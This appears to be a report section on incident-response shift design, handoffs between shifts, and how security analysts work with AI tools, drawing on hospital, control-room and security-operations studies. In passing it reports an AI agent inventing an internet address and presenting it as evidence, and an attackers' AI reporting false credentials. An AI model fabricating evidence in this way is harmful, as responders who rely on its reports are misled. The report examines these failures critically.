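*Shift and night work and long working hours* concludes that shift work that includes nights carries a substantially higher accident risk, but that working only nights may give some protection because the body clock adjusts. This seems to conflict with the finding that risk rises with each successive night, but both could be true if adjustment takes longer than a few nights. A responder who moves to nights for one incident may then go home before gaining the protection that an analyst who works nights all year may have. People who stay in permanent night jobs may also tolerate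 nights unusually well, so a manager shouldn't expect the same result from someone who didn't choose them.

On-call cover needs the fewest people, because they can sleep when nothing happens. In *Multivariate analysis of the impact of sleep and working hours*, a survey of 661 doctors in training, those who worked more than six on-call shifts a month had 87% higher odds of reporting a medical error. Busier hospitals might account for some of the difference. On-call cover suits the first hour of an incident, but during a long one it requires people to work all day and answer calls all night.

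Teams in different time zones can avoid night work. If a company has responders in Paris and San Francisco, which are usually nine hours apart, the Paris team can work from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. and the San Francisco team can cover the other 12 hours, from 11 a.m. to 11 p.m. local time. Everyone can sleep at night, and the teams hand over the work twice a day, as they would with 12-hour shifts in one office.

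The hospital trials did not test anything like handing an incident to a rested team in another office. *Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety?* describes the closest evidence, a New York study in which complications were more common when another doctor covered for the patient's own. It suggests that a tired doctor who knows the patient may give better care than a rested one who doesn't. Similarly, a rested team in San Francisco might do worse than a tired one in Paris if it has never worked on the Paris office's systems. Regular joint work before an incident would reduce that risk.

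### Limits that rest on custom

Official limits on hours tend to be more precise than the evidence. According to the TUC, the UK rail regulator advises limiting day shifts to 12 hours and night shifts to ten, with at least 12 hours' rest between shifts and 14 between night shifts. The accident data support stricter limits for nights, but they don't show that the limit should be ten hours.

*Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, which covers French intensive care units, sets limits of four night shifts a month and at least three days between shifts, but labels them "expert opinion". It also cites a trial in which intensive care trainees worked schedules of 12, 16 or 24 hours, with no difference in adverse events.

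Guidance on incident response is vaguer. In 2012, NIST warned about the strain of combining incident work with on-call duty but set no limit on hours. Twelve-hour shifts are popular in emergencies at least partly because two of them fill a day. That is a good reason to use them, but it isn't evidence that people stay accurate for 12 hours.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets out no ideal rota because no single system suits everyone. Its *New guidance on managing shift work* tells employers to assess workload, the timing and length of shifts, the direction of rotation, and breaks. HSE's *Why is fatigue important?* adds that employers must manage the risks of fatigue even when staff are willing to work extra hours. During an intrusion, the most committed responders may be the least willing to stop working.

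### How many people a week takes

Filling one seat for all 168 hours of a week takes about five people, because leave and training reduce a 40-hour contract to about 34 hours on duty. It would take 4.2 people if each worked the full 40 hours.

A serious incident needs people in several roles at once. Suppose the manufacturer wants to fill six roles around the clock: leading the response, watching for new activity, cutting off machines and accounts, tracing the intruder, restoring systems, and dealing with customers and regulators. That takes 1,008 person-hours a week, or 84 shifts of 12 hours.

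| Hours per person | 12-hour shifts per person | People needed for six roles | Average roles filled by 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 60 | 5 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 48 | 4 | 21 | 3.4 |

Twelve people can fill all six roles only if nobody takes a day off. The last column shows the effect of giving people more rest without adding staff. If each person works 60 hours a week, an average of 4.3 people are on duty instead of six, so each has 40% more work. In ROSTERS, patients per doctor rose by about 31%.

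Eight-hour shifts would not require more people than 12-hour shifts for the same weekly hours. At 48 hours a week, 21 people would each work six shifts instead of four. They would avoid the riskier hours at the end of a long shift but have one day off a week instead of three, and each role would be handed over three times a day instead of twice.

### What a small organisation can do

Few companies have 21 responders, and the most common size for an operations centre is ten people. Hospitals run short of staff too. In Israel, some hospitals that shortened shifts in a 2023 pilot went back to 24-hour shifts, and Daitch and colleagues attribute the reversal to shortages of staff, money and supervisors.

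A small team can start by deciding which roles need someone awake at night. Much of the work in an incident can wait until morning, unlike the care of patients in intensive care. Press enquiries and the restoration of most machines can usually wait. The manufacturer could keep one person on duty at night to watch for new activity and cut off machines. Rules agreed beforehand would set out what that person or the security software may shut down. The other five roles would run for 12 hours a day. This would take 588 person-hours a week, instead of 1,008 to staff all six roles around the clock, so ten people could manage it at just under 59 hours each.

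That is still a hard week, and the person on duty at night has nobody to catch their mistakes. Adding a second person at night would raise the average to 67 hours. If the intruder is still spreading, that may be worth it for the first night or two, while the tracing work can't wait.

The team should also let some people sleep through the first call. Suppose the manufacturer has four responders and the phone rings at 2:30 on Saturday morning. If all four come in, by 6:30 that evening they will have been awake for about 16 hours, the point at which lapses typically start to increase. If two come in and the others sleep until 8:00, the second pair can take over at 2:00 in the afternoon and work until midnight. The first pair then gets ten hours off, which is less than the rail regulator advises but enough for some proper sleep.

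A manager who names the second pair in the rota in advance can make it easier to resist waking everybody in the first hours, when the incident feels most urgent and letting colleagues sleep seems wasteful.

Pairs who alternate like this each work 84 hours a week. The manufacturer could keep that up for a weekend, but an intrusion that lasts into the following week would require outside help. Response firms may be full by then, as many were in October 2026, so the manufacturer should arrange help before an incident. The contract should specify how many people will come, how soon, and whether they will cover nights, because agreeing on an hourly rate alone doesn't reserve anyone. The outside responders also need accounts and an introduction to the network, or the manufacturer's own staff will have to stay awake to guide them.

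The manufacturer should also ask how many other customers those responders have promised to help, since a wave of automated intrusions could hit several customers in the same week.

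## Studies of handoffs between shifts

Shorter shifts help only if each new shift can continue the previous shift's work. A handoff is the transfer of information and responsibility from one shift to the next. Researchers have studied handoffs in hospitals and control rooms for decades, but only recently among incident responders.

### What the next shift needs to know

A responder who starts work at the manufacturer on Monday evening first needs to know what the team has confirmed, what it only suspects, and which explanations are still possible. The responder also needs a list of finished and unfinished actions, to avoid repeating work or wrongly assuming that a colleague has done it, and needs to know what would make the team change its plan.

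Doctors pass on much the same things when a patient moves from the emergency department to a ward. According to *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, they hand over diagnostic reasoning, pending tests and thresholds for escalating care along with the patient.

*Passing the Baton* (Kent, Tuptuk and Becker, 2026) presents two draft handoff guides for incident response teams. One is a checklist of 22 questions adapted from Australian government guidance, and the other is a ten-part form modelled on factory handovers. Both cover what the team has done and will do next, but neither includes a prompt for competing explanations or for what would change the plan. The checklist has a question about what the team believes caused the incident, which invites a single answer.

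### How a guess becomes a fact

Here are three invented handoff notes about how the intruder got into the manufacturer's network:

| Handoff | Note |
|---|---|
| Saturday, 2 p.m. | Possibly a stolen backup password. Nobody has checked the remote-access logs. |
| Sunday, 2 a.m. | Probably the backup password. |
| Sunday, 2 p.m. | Entry: backup password, now changed. |

Each writer shortens the note a little, without meaning to deceive anyone. By Sunday afternoon, the note no longer includes the doubt or the reminder to check the logs that could have settled the question. A reader of all three notes may also think that three shifts independently reached the same conclusion, when two of them only copied the first.

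Courtesy can make this worse. In interviews for *Dropping the baton*, emergency doctors described pressure to be "nice" to the next doctor by handing over neat summaries with decisive plans. Doctors then come to expect such summaries, and an honest "we don't know yet" may look like unfinished work.

Statistics about handoffs can turn into stronger claims in the same way. In their literature review, Kent and colleagues attribute 80% of major hospital errors to miscommunication during handoffs, but in their conclusion they attribute 80% of all errors in healthcare to it.

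Experiments show that the wording of a handoff can influence the recipient. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, clinicians picked up the speaker's bias as a key point 53% of the time after a biased handoff and 14% of the time after a neutral one. Those who picked it up recalled the clinical facts less accurately than those who did not (85% against 93%).

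Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, gave 39 emergency doctors one of two versions of a written case, with identical facts. One version opened with the classic signs of a blood clot in the lung, in the usual medical terms. The other scattered the signs through the text in less specific words. Doctors who read the first version were more likely to list a clot as a possible diagnosis and, if they listed it, more likely to put it first. Here the framing helped the doctors because it favoured the intended diagnosis.

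Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan (2025), in *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, found no effect from a misleading handoff, but their task was too hard to show whether the handoff delayed anyone. In their simulation, 34 doctors took over an anaesthetised patient whose breathing tube then became blocked. Half had read that the patient was healthy, and half that the patient had badly controlled asthma, which can cause similar signs. The median time to the correct diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups, but the simulation ended 240 seconds after the patient's oxygen began to fall, so the typical doctor in either group had probably run out of time. Only 13 of the 34 removed the blocked tube.

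### I-PASS in nine hospitals

Some of the strongest evidence that better handoffs prevent harm comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study of 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers counted errors for six months, spent the next six introducing a programme called I-PASS, and then counted errors again over the same six months a year later.

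I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. Doctors in training also attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
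| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 | −36% |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 | No clear change |
| Harm not caused by an error | 3.0 | 2.8 | No clear change |

Handoffs became more complete but hardly longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

The main weakness is that the study had no comparison hospitals without the programme, so other improvements during the year could have contributed to the result. The nurses who looked for errors also knew whether the programme had started, although the two doctors who classified each suspected error did not. However, harm that better handoffs could not have prevented stayed about the same, as expected if the programme was responsible for the reduction in other harm.

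The hospitals' individual results are another reason for caution. Two of them started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, about twice the rate of the next highest, and accounted for almost two-thirds of the fall in the number of errors. Unusually high rates often drop without any intervention. At the other seven hospitals, the rate fell from 17.3 to 15.1, or 13%. Three hospitals had no clear improvement in errors even though their handoffs got better.

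Later research shows more clearly that I-PASS improves communication than that it reduces harm. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 handoffs and found that eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months. They found no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions and urinary infections, but handoffs may have little influence on those. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites other studies that report lasting gains in patient safety in various settings.

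I-PASS gives the manufacturer a good reason to practise handoffs before an incident. It is weaker evidence for just handing out a card with five headings, because the hospitals introduced the headings, training and feedback together and nobody can tell which of them mattered.

### Space, nuclear, rail and ambulance control

Control rooms resemble incident response more than children's wards do, because the system keeps changing during the handoff. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) looked for 21 handoff strategies in earlier observations of space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, a US railway dispatch centre and a Toronto ambulance dispatch centre.

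People in all four settings briefed their replacements face to face, usually in 15 minutes or less, and the replacements asked questions. It was always clear who was in charge. One ambulance dispatcher considered it "almost insulting" for a replacement to plug in a headset before the outgoing dispatcher had handed over. Ambulance dispatchers also changed shifts ten minutes before the crews did, so the two groups never changed over at the same time.

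Mission control had the most thorough handoffs. Outgoing controllers wrote a summary before the briefing and stayed for an hour afterwards to correct misunderstandings. They also explained their position on decisions that might come up again. For example, one controller told the incoming controller why they wanted to switch off a leaking power unit during re-entry. Controllers once delayed a handoff for several hours because they had not yet diagnosed a fault.

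The observers never saw anyone read information back or go through topics in a fixed order, which are both central to I-PASS. This doesn't show that either practice is useless, because Patterson and colleagues recorded what people did without measuring whether it worked. The observers had also collected their notes for other purposes.

### What incident responders report

For the two draft guides, Kent and colleagues interviewed six responders in four countries. Five of the six worked for firms that sell security services. Their most common complaint was missing or outdated information. One said that a note written at 9:00 a.m. might be wrong by 9:30. Another said that overworked analysts rush the handoff because they want to go home.

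Handoffs also accumulate during long incidents. After three days and three nights, a newcomer would have to read about six old ones to understand what had happened, and another participant said that people start to ignore the older ones. One responder suggested an entry that stays in every new handoff until someone removes it. This would save reading, but responders could also keep relying on a wrong guess for days unless the entry includes its author and the evidence behind it.

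Five of the six participants preferred the ten-part form but wanted it shorter. The sixth, the only one from an internal team, preferred the checklist because most of the information in the form would already be in the team's ticketing system. Several participants use the handoff mainly to point colleagues to the right ticket. Working from home can also limit what people pass on. One participant would have had to whisper a 7 a.m. briefing while others in the house slept.

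In *Handover Communications in Software Operations*, Todd found similar problems among engineers at a network operations centre and a customer support centre. One engineer kept the handoff form open all day and updated it as things changed, but complained that colleagues posted their notes and left at once. The engineer thought that even five or ten minutes for questions would help.

These interviews describe plausible ways to lose information, but they don't show how often it happens or whether intruders get further as a result. None of Kent and colleagues' participants pass incidents between time zones, and neither guide was tested during an incident. Kent and colleagues cite a field study of incident response teams by Nyre-Yu, Gutzwiller and Caldwell as evidence that handoffs vary widely between organisations. In *Insights and Recommendations for Improving Handoff Processes in Cybersecurity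 Operations Centers*, Brennan, Fausett and Lazzara (2026) describe a "dearth of research" and base their advice on healthcare and other high-risk industries.

Organisers of cyber exercises could supply the missing numbers by asking the outgoing and incoming teams the same 30 questions about the attack and counting how many the incoming team can't answer.

### Nineteen handoffs or twenty-nine

Ten days of continuous cover takes 20 shifts of 12 hours, with 19 handoffs, or 30 shifts of eight hours, with 29 handoffs. If each handoff had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of losing an important fact, the chance of losing at least one over the ten days would be 32% with 12-hour shifts and 44% with eight-hour shifts.

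However, a responder who has worked for eight hours may give a better handoff than one who has worked for 12. Eight-hour shifts need three handoffs a day rather than two, so each handoff would have to be about a third less likely to lose a fact to keep the total lost from rising. The responders' accounts of rushed handoffs make some difference plausible, but can't show whether it is that large.

Handoffs also give someone new a chance to notice a mistake. At 16 handoffs in mission control, incoming staff asked 75 questions. Eight, such as "Do you know that for sure?", were meant to catch errors. Patterson and colleagues don't report how many of the eight uncovered a mistake, but they cite other research in which a fresh perspective helped people detect fixation on a wrong explanation.

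The benefit depends on how new the incoming person is. Wilkinson and Lardner (2013), in *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield*, reviewed industrial handoffs after the 2005 explosion at a British oil depot. They point out that on 12-hour shifts the same two people often relieve each other. This helps continuity, but one can give the other a wrong picture of the situation and get it back 12 hours later, with nobody else to challenge it. Three teams on eight-hour shifts could also pass a mistake around, but one more person would have a chance to question it.

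Overlap takes more staff time when shifts are shorter. If the manufacturer fills six roles around the clock for ten days, an extra hour at each handoff adds 114 person-hours to the base 1,440 with 12-hour shifts, and 174 with eight-hour shifts. A team that barely has enough people for two shifts a day will probably have to accept 12-hour shifts, but it could still invite someone from outside the incident to one handoff a day. For a team with enough people, the larger number of handoffs is a weak reason to reject eight-hour shifts, given the higher accident risk late in a long shift.

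### A handoff on Monday evening

By Monday the manufacturer has hired outside help, and a consultant who has never seen its network will lead the night shift. Wilkinson and Lardner would count this as a high-risk handoff for two reasons: the newcomer has little experience of the site, and the system is in trouble. At 7:30 p.m. the day lead brings the shared log up to date and writes this summary:

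| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The intruder used the backup account on four servers. At 4:20 p.m. we found the same malware on a design computer that this account can't reach. |
| Possible explanations | A second stolen account, or a flaw in the remote-access software. We have ruled out neither. |
| Done | We disabled the backup account and isolated three servers. The fourth schedules production and is still running. |
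| Pending | An analyst is checking the remote-access logs and will report by 10 p.m. |
| Would change the plan | Any suspicious login to the scheduling server. Phone the operations director about stopping production. |
| Who decides | The day lead, until the night lead takes over aloud. Only the director can stop production. |

The briefing starts at 7:40. The analyst watching the live display changed shifts at seven, so does not have to attend. At 7:52 the analyst sees an engineer's account log in to the scheduling server, although the engineer is on holiday.

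The day lead is still in charge, so the briefing stops. The day lead tells the analyst to disable the account and phones the director, who agrees to stop production. The consultant listens but gives no orders. Without a named decision-maker, both leads might phone the director, or each might leave it to the other. AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide to handoffs, reports that investigations of serious hospital errors have repeatedly found unclear authority, or an unclear moment of transfer, to be a major contributor.

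By 8:05 they can continue, but the summary is already out of date. They correct it from the log, where the analyst has recorded the login and each action with its time. The consultant reads the situation back, saying that the intruder had a second account, so the remote-access software is not to blame. The day lead objects that the intruder may have used a flaw in that software to steal both passwords. Without the read-back, the night shift might have cancelled the check of the remote-access logs.

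At 8:15 the consultant says, "I have the incident," and the analyst logs the time. The day lead stays until nine to answer questions and then goes home to sleep.

Waiting for the emergency to pass before transferring responsibility worked here because the wait was only 13 minutes. AI agents may not pause, so a day lead who waits for a quiet moment could still be on duty at midnight. The team could limit the wait to, for example, 30 minutes and then transfer one job at a time, starting with those the attack hasn't affected.

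The evidence for these steps is uneven. Read-back was part of I-PASS, a programme with measured results, though nobody knows how much it contributed to them. Observers saw the overlap and the delayed transfer as regular practices in mission control, and responders and engineers report that a live log helps them.

### Summaries written by AI

An AI model could rewrite the manufacturer's summary within seconds of the login at 7:52 and condense six old handoffs into one page for the consultant. This would help with two of the complaints in the interviews, outdated notes and too much to read. Whether it makes handoffs safer depends on how often the model leaves out something important or adds something false.

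Kent and colleagues, Todd, and the I-PASS researchers did not measure either rate for AI-written summaries. Patterson and colleagues thought that automatic logs should supplement conversation but not replace it, because the logs of 2004 couldn't pick out significant changes or urgent priorities. Current models can attempt that, so this objection is dated, but the person taking over still needs someone to question.

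A team can measure both rates on its own past incidents by listing the facts that mattered and checking the model's summaries against them. The test has to be fairly large, because even if the summaries include all of 100 listed facts, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Even a low omission rate adds up if each summary is based on the last one. If a model drops 5% of the facts each time, only about 74% of Saturday's facts will remain after six rounds. If it works from the full log every time, it still misses 5%, but a fact missing from one summary can reappear in the next. The same arithmetic applies to people who write each handoff from the previous one.

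Linking each statement in the summary to a log entry would help the consultant catch false additions. If the summary wrongly says that someone disabled an account, the linked entry won't support the claim. Links can't reveal omissions, because an omitted event has no statement to link. The day lead is more likely to notice omissions, so they should read the summary before leaving.

The log may also contain false statements. In the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers' AI sometimes reported credentials that didn't work. If responders recover such an agent's notes and use a model to summarise them, the summary could present the agent's mistaken claims to the next shift as confirmed facts.

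## Experiments and field studies of responders working with AI

Besides writing handoff summaries, a model at the manufacturer could dismiss harmless alerts before anyone sees them, trace the backup account through the logs and draft a conclusion, or explain an unfamiliar command to the responder at four in the morning. Each use saves work but gives someone something new to check.

| Use of AI | Work it removes | Checking it adds |
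|---|---|---|
| Filtering alerts | Reading most of the harmless alerts | Looking for attacks among the alerts it dismissed |
| Investigating and drafting | Searching separate logs and writing the report | Comparing each claim with the evidence and looking for gaps |
| Answering questions | Looking up commands, rewording text | Judging each answer before relying on it |

Responders can probably catch a wrong answer to a question most easily, because they are already looking at the command it concerns. A filter's mistakes are the hardest to catch, because responders no longer see the alerts it dismisses.

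### Why a team can do worse than its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better, adding AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54. Two tasks that one research team ran in the same way illustrate this:

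| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended on when people overruled it. In the hotel review experiment, the score fell from 73 to 69. This could happen, for example, if people overruled the AI on 20 of every 100 reviews, correcting eight mistakes and introducing 12. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

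Within the same hour, a responder could do one task better than a model and another task worse. The manufacturer's own staff probably know better than any model whether the backup account ever behaves oddly, but a model may be better at finding that account in a million log entries.

Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people had to choose between fixed options, such as "malicious" and "harmless". When people had to create something, such as a text, the average gain was small and could be due to chance. Explanations and confidence scores made no clear difference on average. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task, too few to show whether that works better.

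The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has improved a lot since. If anything, this makes the losses more relevant, because the AI will outperform the human on the team more often.

### Following bad advice and trusting silence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it produces. Someone makes an error of commission by following incorrect advice, such as advice to isolate a healthy server, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the machine didn't flag. Complacency, which is closely related, is checking less because a system has worked well so far.

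The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work and when they viewed AI more favourably. A night analyst can agree with an AI that an alert is harmless in one click, but disagreeing may take twenty minutes.

Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real job, and these included all four that found no evidence of the bias.

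Researchers haven't established that tired responders rely on AI more, though it seems likely. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, research is inconclusive on whether workload, inexperience and time pressure cause automation bias.

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in operations centres, from 17 organisations. Almost all gave over-reliance the highest rating among five risks of using language models, and they named exhaustion and time pressure among its causes. A few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager predicted that people would skip a review because the tool had been working fine, then skip it again until nobody noticed how many decisions the model was making.

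### A Microsoft trial with planted mistakes

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured how professional analysts respond to mistakes made by an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

The trial randomly assigned 167 analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. The first group worked without AI. The second saw the AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had labeled malicious at the top of the queue. The third saw the emails in the same order but didn't know an AI had set it. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the original collection, so Bono added errors by attaching false verdicts to some emails.

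With the agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The figure fell to 3.1 when Bono assumed a less accurate agent and a larger share of malicious emails. For both figures, Bono assumed that analysts read only the emails the agent flagged. This shorter queue accounted for about four-fifths of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for the rest.

Analysts didn't simply approve the agent's accusations. They spent about 50% more time on malicious emails than the group without AI, and were about equally likely to be fooled when the agent wrongly called an email malicious. They did much worse when it wrongly cleared one:

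| Emails that the agent judged harmless | Analysts who saw its verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails missed | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless emails called malicious | 14% | 35% |

These averages imply that the two groups were about equally good at telling attacks from harmless emails, with a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1.2 and 1.3. Analysts who saw the verdict needed more evidence before calling an email malicious, with a criterion (c) of about 0.5, compared with −0.3 for the others. Some of this caution was reasonable, since Bono had told them that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Each analyst saw only one malicious email that the agent had cleared, so the percentages are rough.

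Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent clears, because they usually agree with its verdicts. But analysts who saw those verdicts still caught 54% of the attacks the agent had missed. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious. If the agent catches 80% of the attacks and 80% of the emails it flags are malicious, it clears 880 emails, including 24 attacks. At the rates in the trial, analysts reviewing those emails would catch 13 of the attacks and raise about 120 false alarms if they saw the agent's verdicts, or catch 20 and raise about 300 if they didn't. Under Bono's advice, they would not have to read the 880 emails but would catch none of the 24 attacks.

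A simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows the opposite problem, in which a reviewer discards correct warnings. The detector alone caught 98.4% of attacks and raised false alarms on 14.3% of harmless events. When an analyst with 90% accuracy reviewed every alert, detection fell to 88.5% and false alarms to 0.7%. With ten attacks among 10,000 events, adding the analyst would result in about one more missed attack and about 1,360 fewer false alarms. Many operations centres would accept that trade-off for routine alerts, but a team that knows an intruder is in the network might not.

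### Drafts that analysts could check

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a working operations centre at a large US university, where researchers built an AI agent that investigates an alert and drafts the closing report. Two of the researchers worked as analysts during the fieldwork. The agent looks up addresses, searches logs and identifies the owner of a device. It can only read data, so a failed run wastes time but changes nothing on the network.

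Most of the centre's analysts are paid students. The six who used the agent had at least six months' experience, and they chose which tickets to give it. In the first four weeks they used it on only three tickets. They already put screenshots in their own reports as evidence, and were unwilling to accept text from the agent even when it was correct. The researchers then changed the agent so that it attached a screenshot of each page it had consulted. Analysts used it on 105 more tickets over the next nine weeks.

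In half of the 108 tickets, the closing report was at least 96.7% similar to the agent's draft. Analysts used the text of 35 drafts unchanged and wrote ten reports from scratch. They reused the text more readily than the conclusion, keeping the agent's verdict in only 72 cases. They deleted the agent's recommended action in 34 cases and never added a stronger one.

Local knowledge explains many of these changes. Analysts closed 26 of the 40 alerts that the agent marked as uncertain, judging them harmless. Fifteen of these involved a tool for remote access to a private computer, which looks suspicious in most companies but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own machines. A manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model with the same weakness, which kept flagging scheduled nightly backups as data theft. Telling such a model to ignore backups would be as risky for the manufacturer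 as exempting the backup account from alerts.

In 26 tickets, analysts also deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty. They may have had good reasons, but a colleague who later reads such a report can't tell that the agent had expressed doubt. In a long intrusion, the next shift could therefore mistake a guess for a fact.

The agent once invented an internet address and listed it as suspicious. The address fitted the type of alert so well that nothing in the draft distinguished it from real evidence, and the analyst caught it only by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign of vigilance. It is encouraging, but a single case can't show how often analysts would catch such errors. Nobody independently repeated the investigations either, so the number of wrong verdicts that both the agent and the analyst accepted is unknown.

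The researchers estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30 to 50% of their time. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the agent and estimated that they took about 15 minutes without it. Another took 20.6 minutes with the agent and estimated eight minutes without it for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The analysts made these estimates from memory, and they may have given the agent tickets that suited it. However, the measured times included interruptions, which could make the savings look smaller than they were.

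The same paper summarises a study by Kramer and colleagues, in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. The summaries a model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained errors. Analysts who wrote with a model's help produced more readable summaries with less effort. These findings are a reason for the day lead to edit an AI-written handoff before forwarding it.

### Questions during an investigation

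Many analysts use a language model like a reference book. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 professional analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. Analysts wanted to understand or write a command in 31% of queries and wanted help with text in 22%. Another 11% concerned code or search patterns. Only 4% asked for a direct verdict, such as whether something was malicious, according to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a summary by the Australian research agency that analysed the logs.

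Conversations were short, and three-quarters of those with more than one query had two or three. Use was very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were in a low-use group. The researchers didn't assess whether GPT-4's answers were right or whether analysts acted on wrong ones. The logs therefore show that analysts mostly made their own decisions, but not whether those decisions improved.

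In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured decisions by 58 participants who weren't professional analysts. When they could question a model, participants wrongly flagged fewer harmless emails and missed fewer intrusions in network data. They also accepted confident answers more readily, including wrong ones. The intrusion results are weak because 24 people judged only two samples alone and then two with the model. They always worked alone first, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

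*From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which analysts worked 22 to 26% faster with AI, although experts were about 26% slower on one response task. Experts may need longer to read and check an AI's answer than to produce their own. They may therefore gain less from AI than beginners, who are less able to notice its mistakes. Some of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed saw the same conflict between who benefits most from AI and who can best check it.

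### Passing uncertain cases to people

A system can handle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person, so that the person doesn't have to check everything. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the basic rule, which is to pass a case to the person when the person is more likely than the model to be right. If the model assigns an 80% probability that a login is harmless and the analyst would be right 85% of the time on such logins, the analyst should get the case.

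That rule treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they aren't in an intrusion. If the model assigns a 97% probability that a login is harmless, there is still a 3% chance of an attack. If a missed attack adds 1,000 hours of work, ignoring the login adds 30 hours on average, far more than the twenty minutes needed to check it.

The rule also needs an estimate of the analyst's accuracy, which changes with fatigue. An analyst who is right 85% of the time when rested may be right only 75% of the time on the third night. The model would then be more likely to be right on the 80% case, so the system should keep the case or wake someone else. A system that learned from daytime decisions would not account for this drop in accuracy.

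Banstola and colleagues' data suggest roughly how such a system would handle real tickets. If people had seen only the 40 alerts that the agent marked as uncertain, they would have had 63% fewer to review, but they would not have seen seven that the agent called malicious and analysts judged harmless. In at least one of these, the agent was clearly wrong, because it treated an example of malware in the alert's background notes as something it had found on the machine. An agent may be confident even when it misreads the evidence, and people who see only its uncertain alerts would not catch those mistakes.

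### How Hugging Face used AI in July 2026

The best-known use of AI in a real response is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in. According to Hugging Face, language models sorted its security data to separate possible attacks from everyday activity. Connections between several of those signals then revealed the intrusion, but the warning didn't reach responders in time to stop the weekend's activity.

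The security team then gave AI agents the full log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed traces to look for on other machines, identified the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face writes that this took hours instead of the usual days.

The team had started with hosted models, which run on their developers' computers. The analysis required sending these models large amounts of real attack code, and the developers' safety filters blocked the requests. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

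The company later published a more detailed reconstruction. According to its summary, which Schneier reproduces, the recovered actions formed about 6,280 groups. The intruder had split many of its programs into pieces and encrypted them, and the models helped decipher most of them.

Hugging Face's account is good evidence that a team can use AI on a real attack of this size, but much weaker evidence of how well the AI worked. Nobody did the same analysis by hand, so the "days" it would have taken is the company's estimate, and Hugging Face published no error rates. If a model labelled one real theft as a decoy, a stolen password might have stayed in use. The account also can't show that language models detected the intrusion sooner than ordinary rules would have. Hugging Face's business is sharing AI models, so it benefits from a story in which a downloadable model was decisive.

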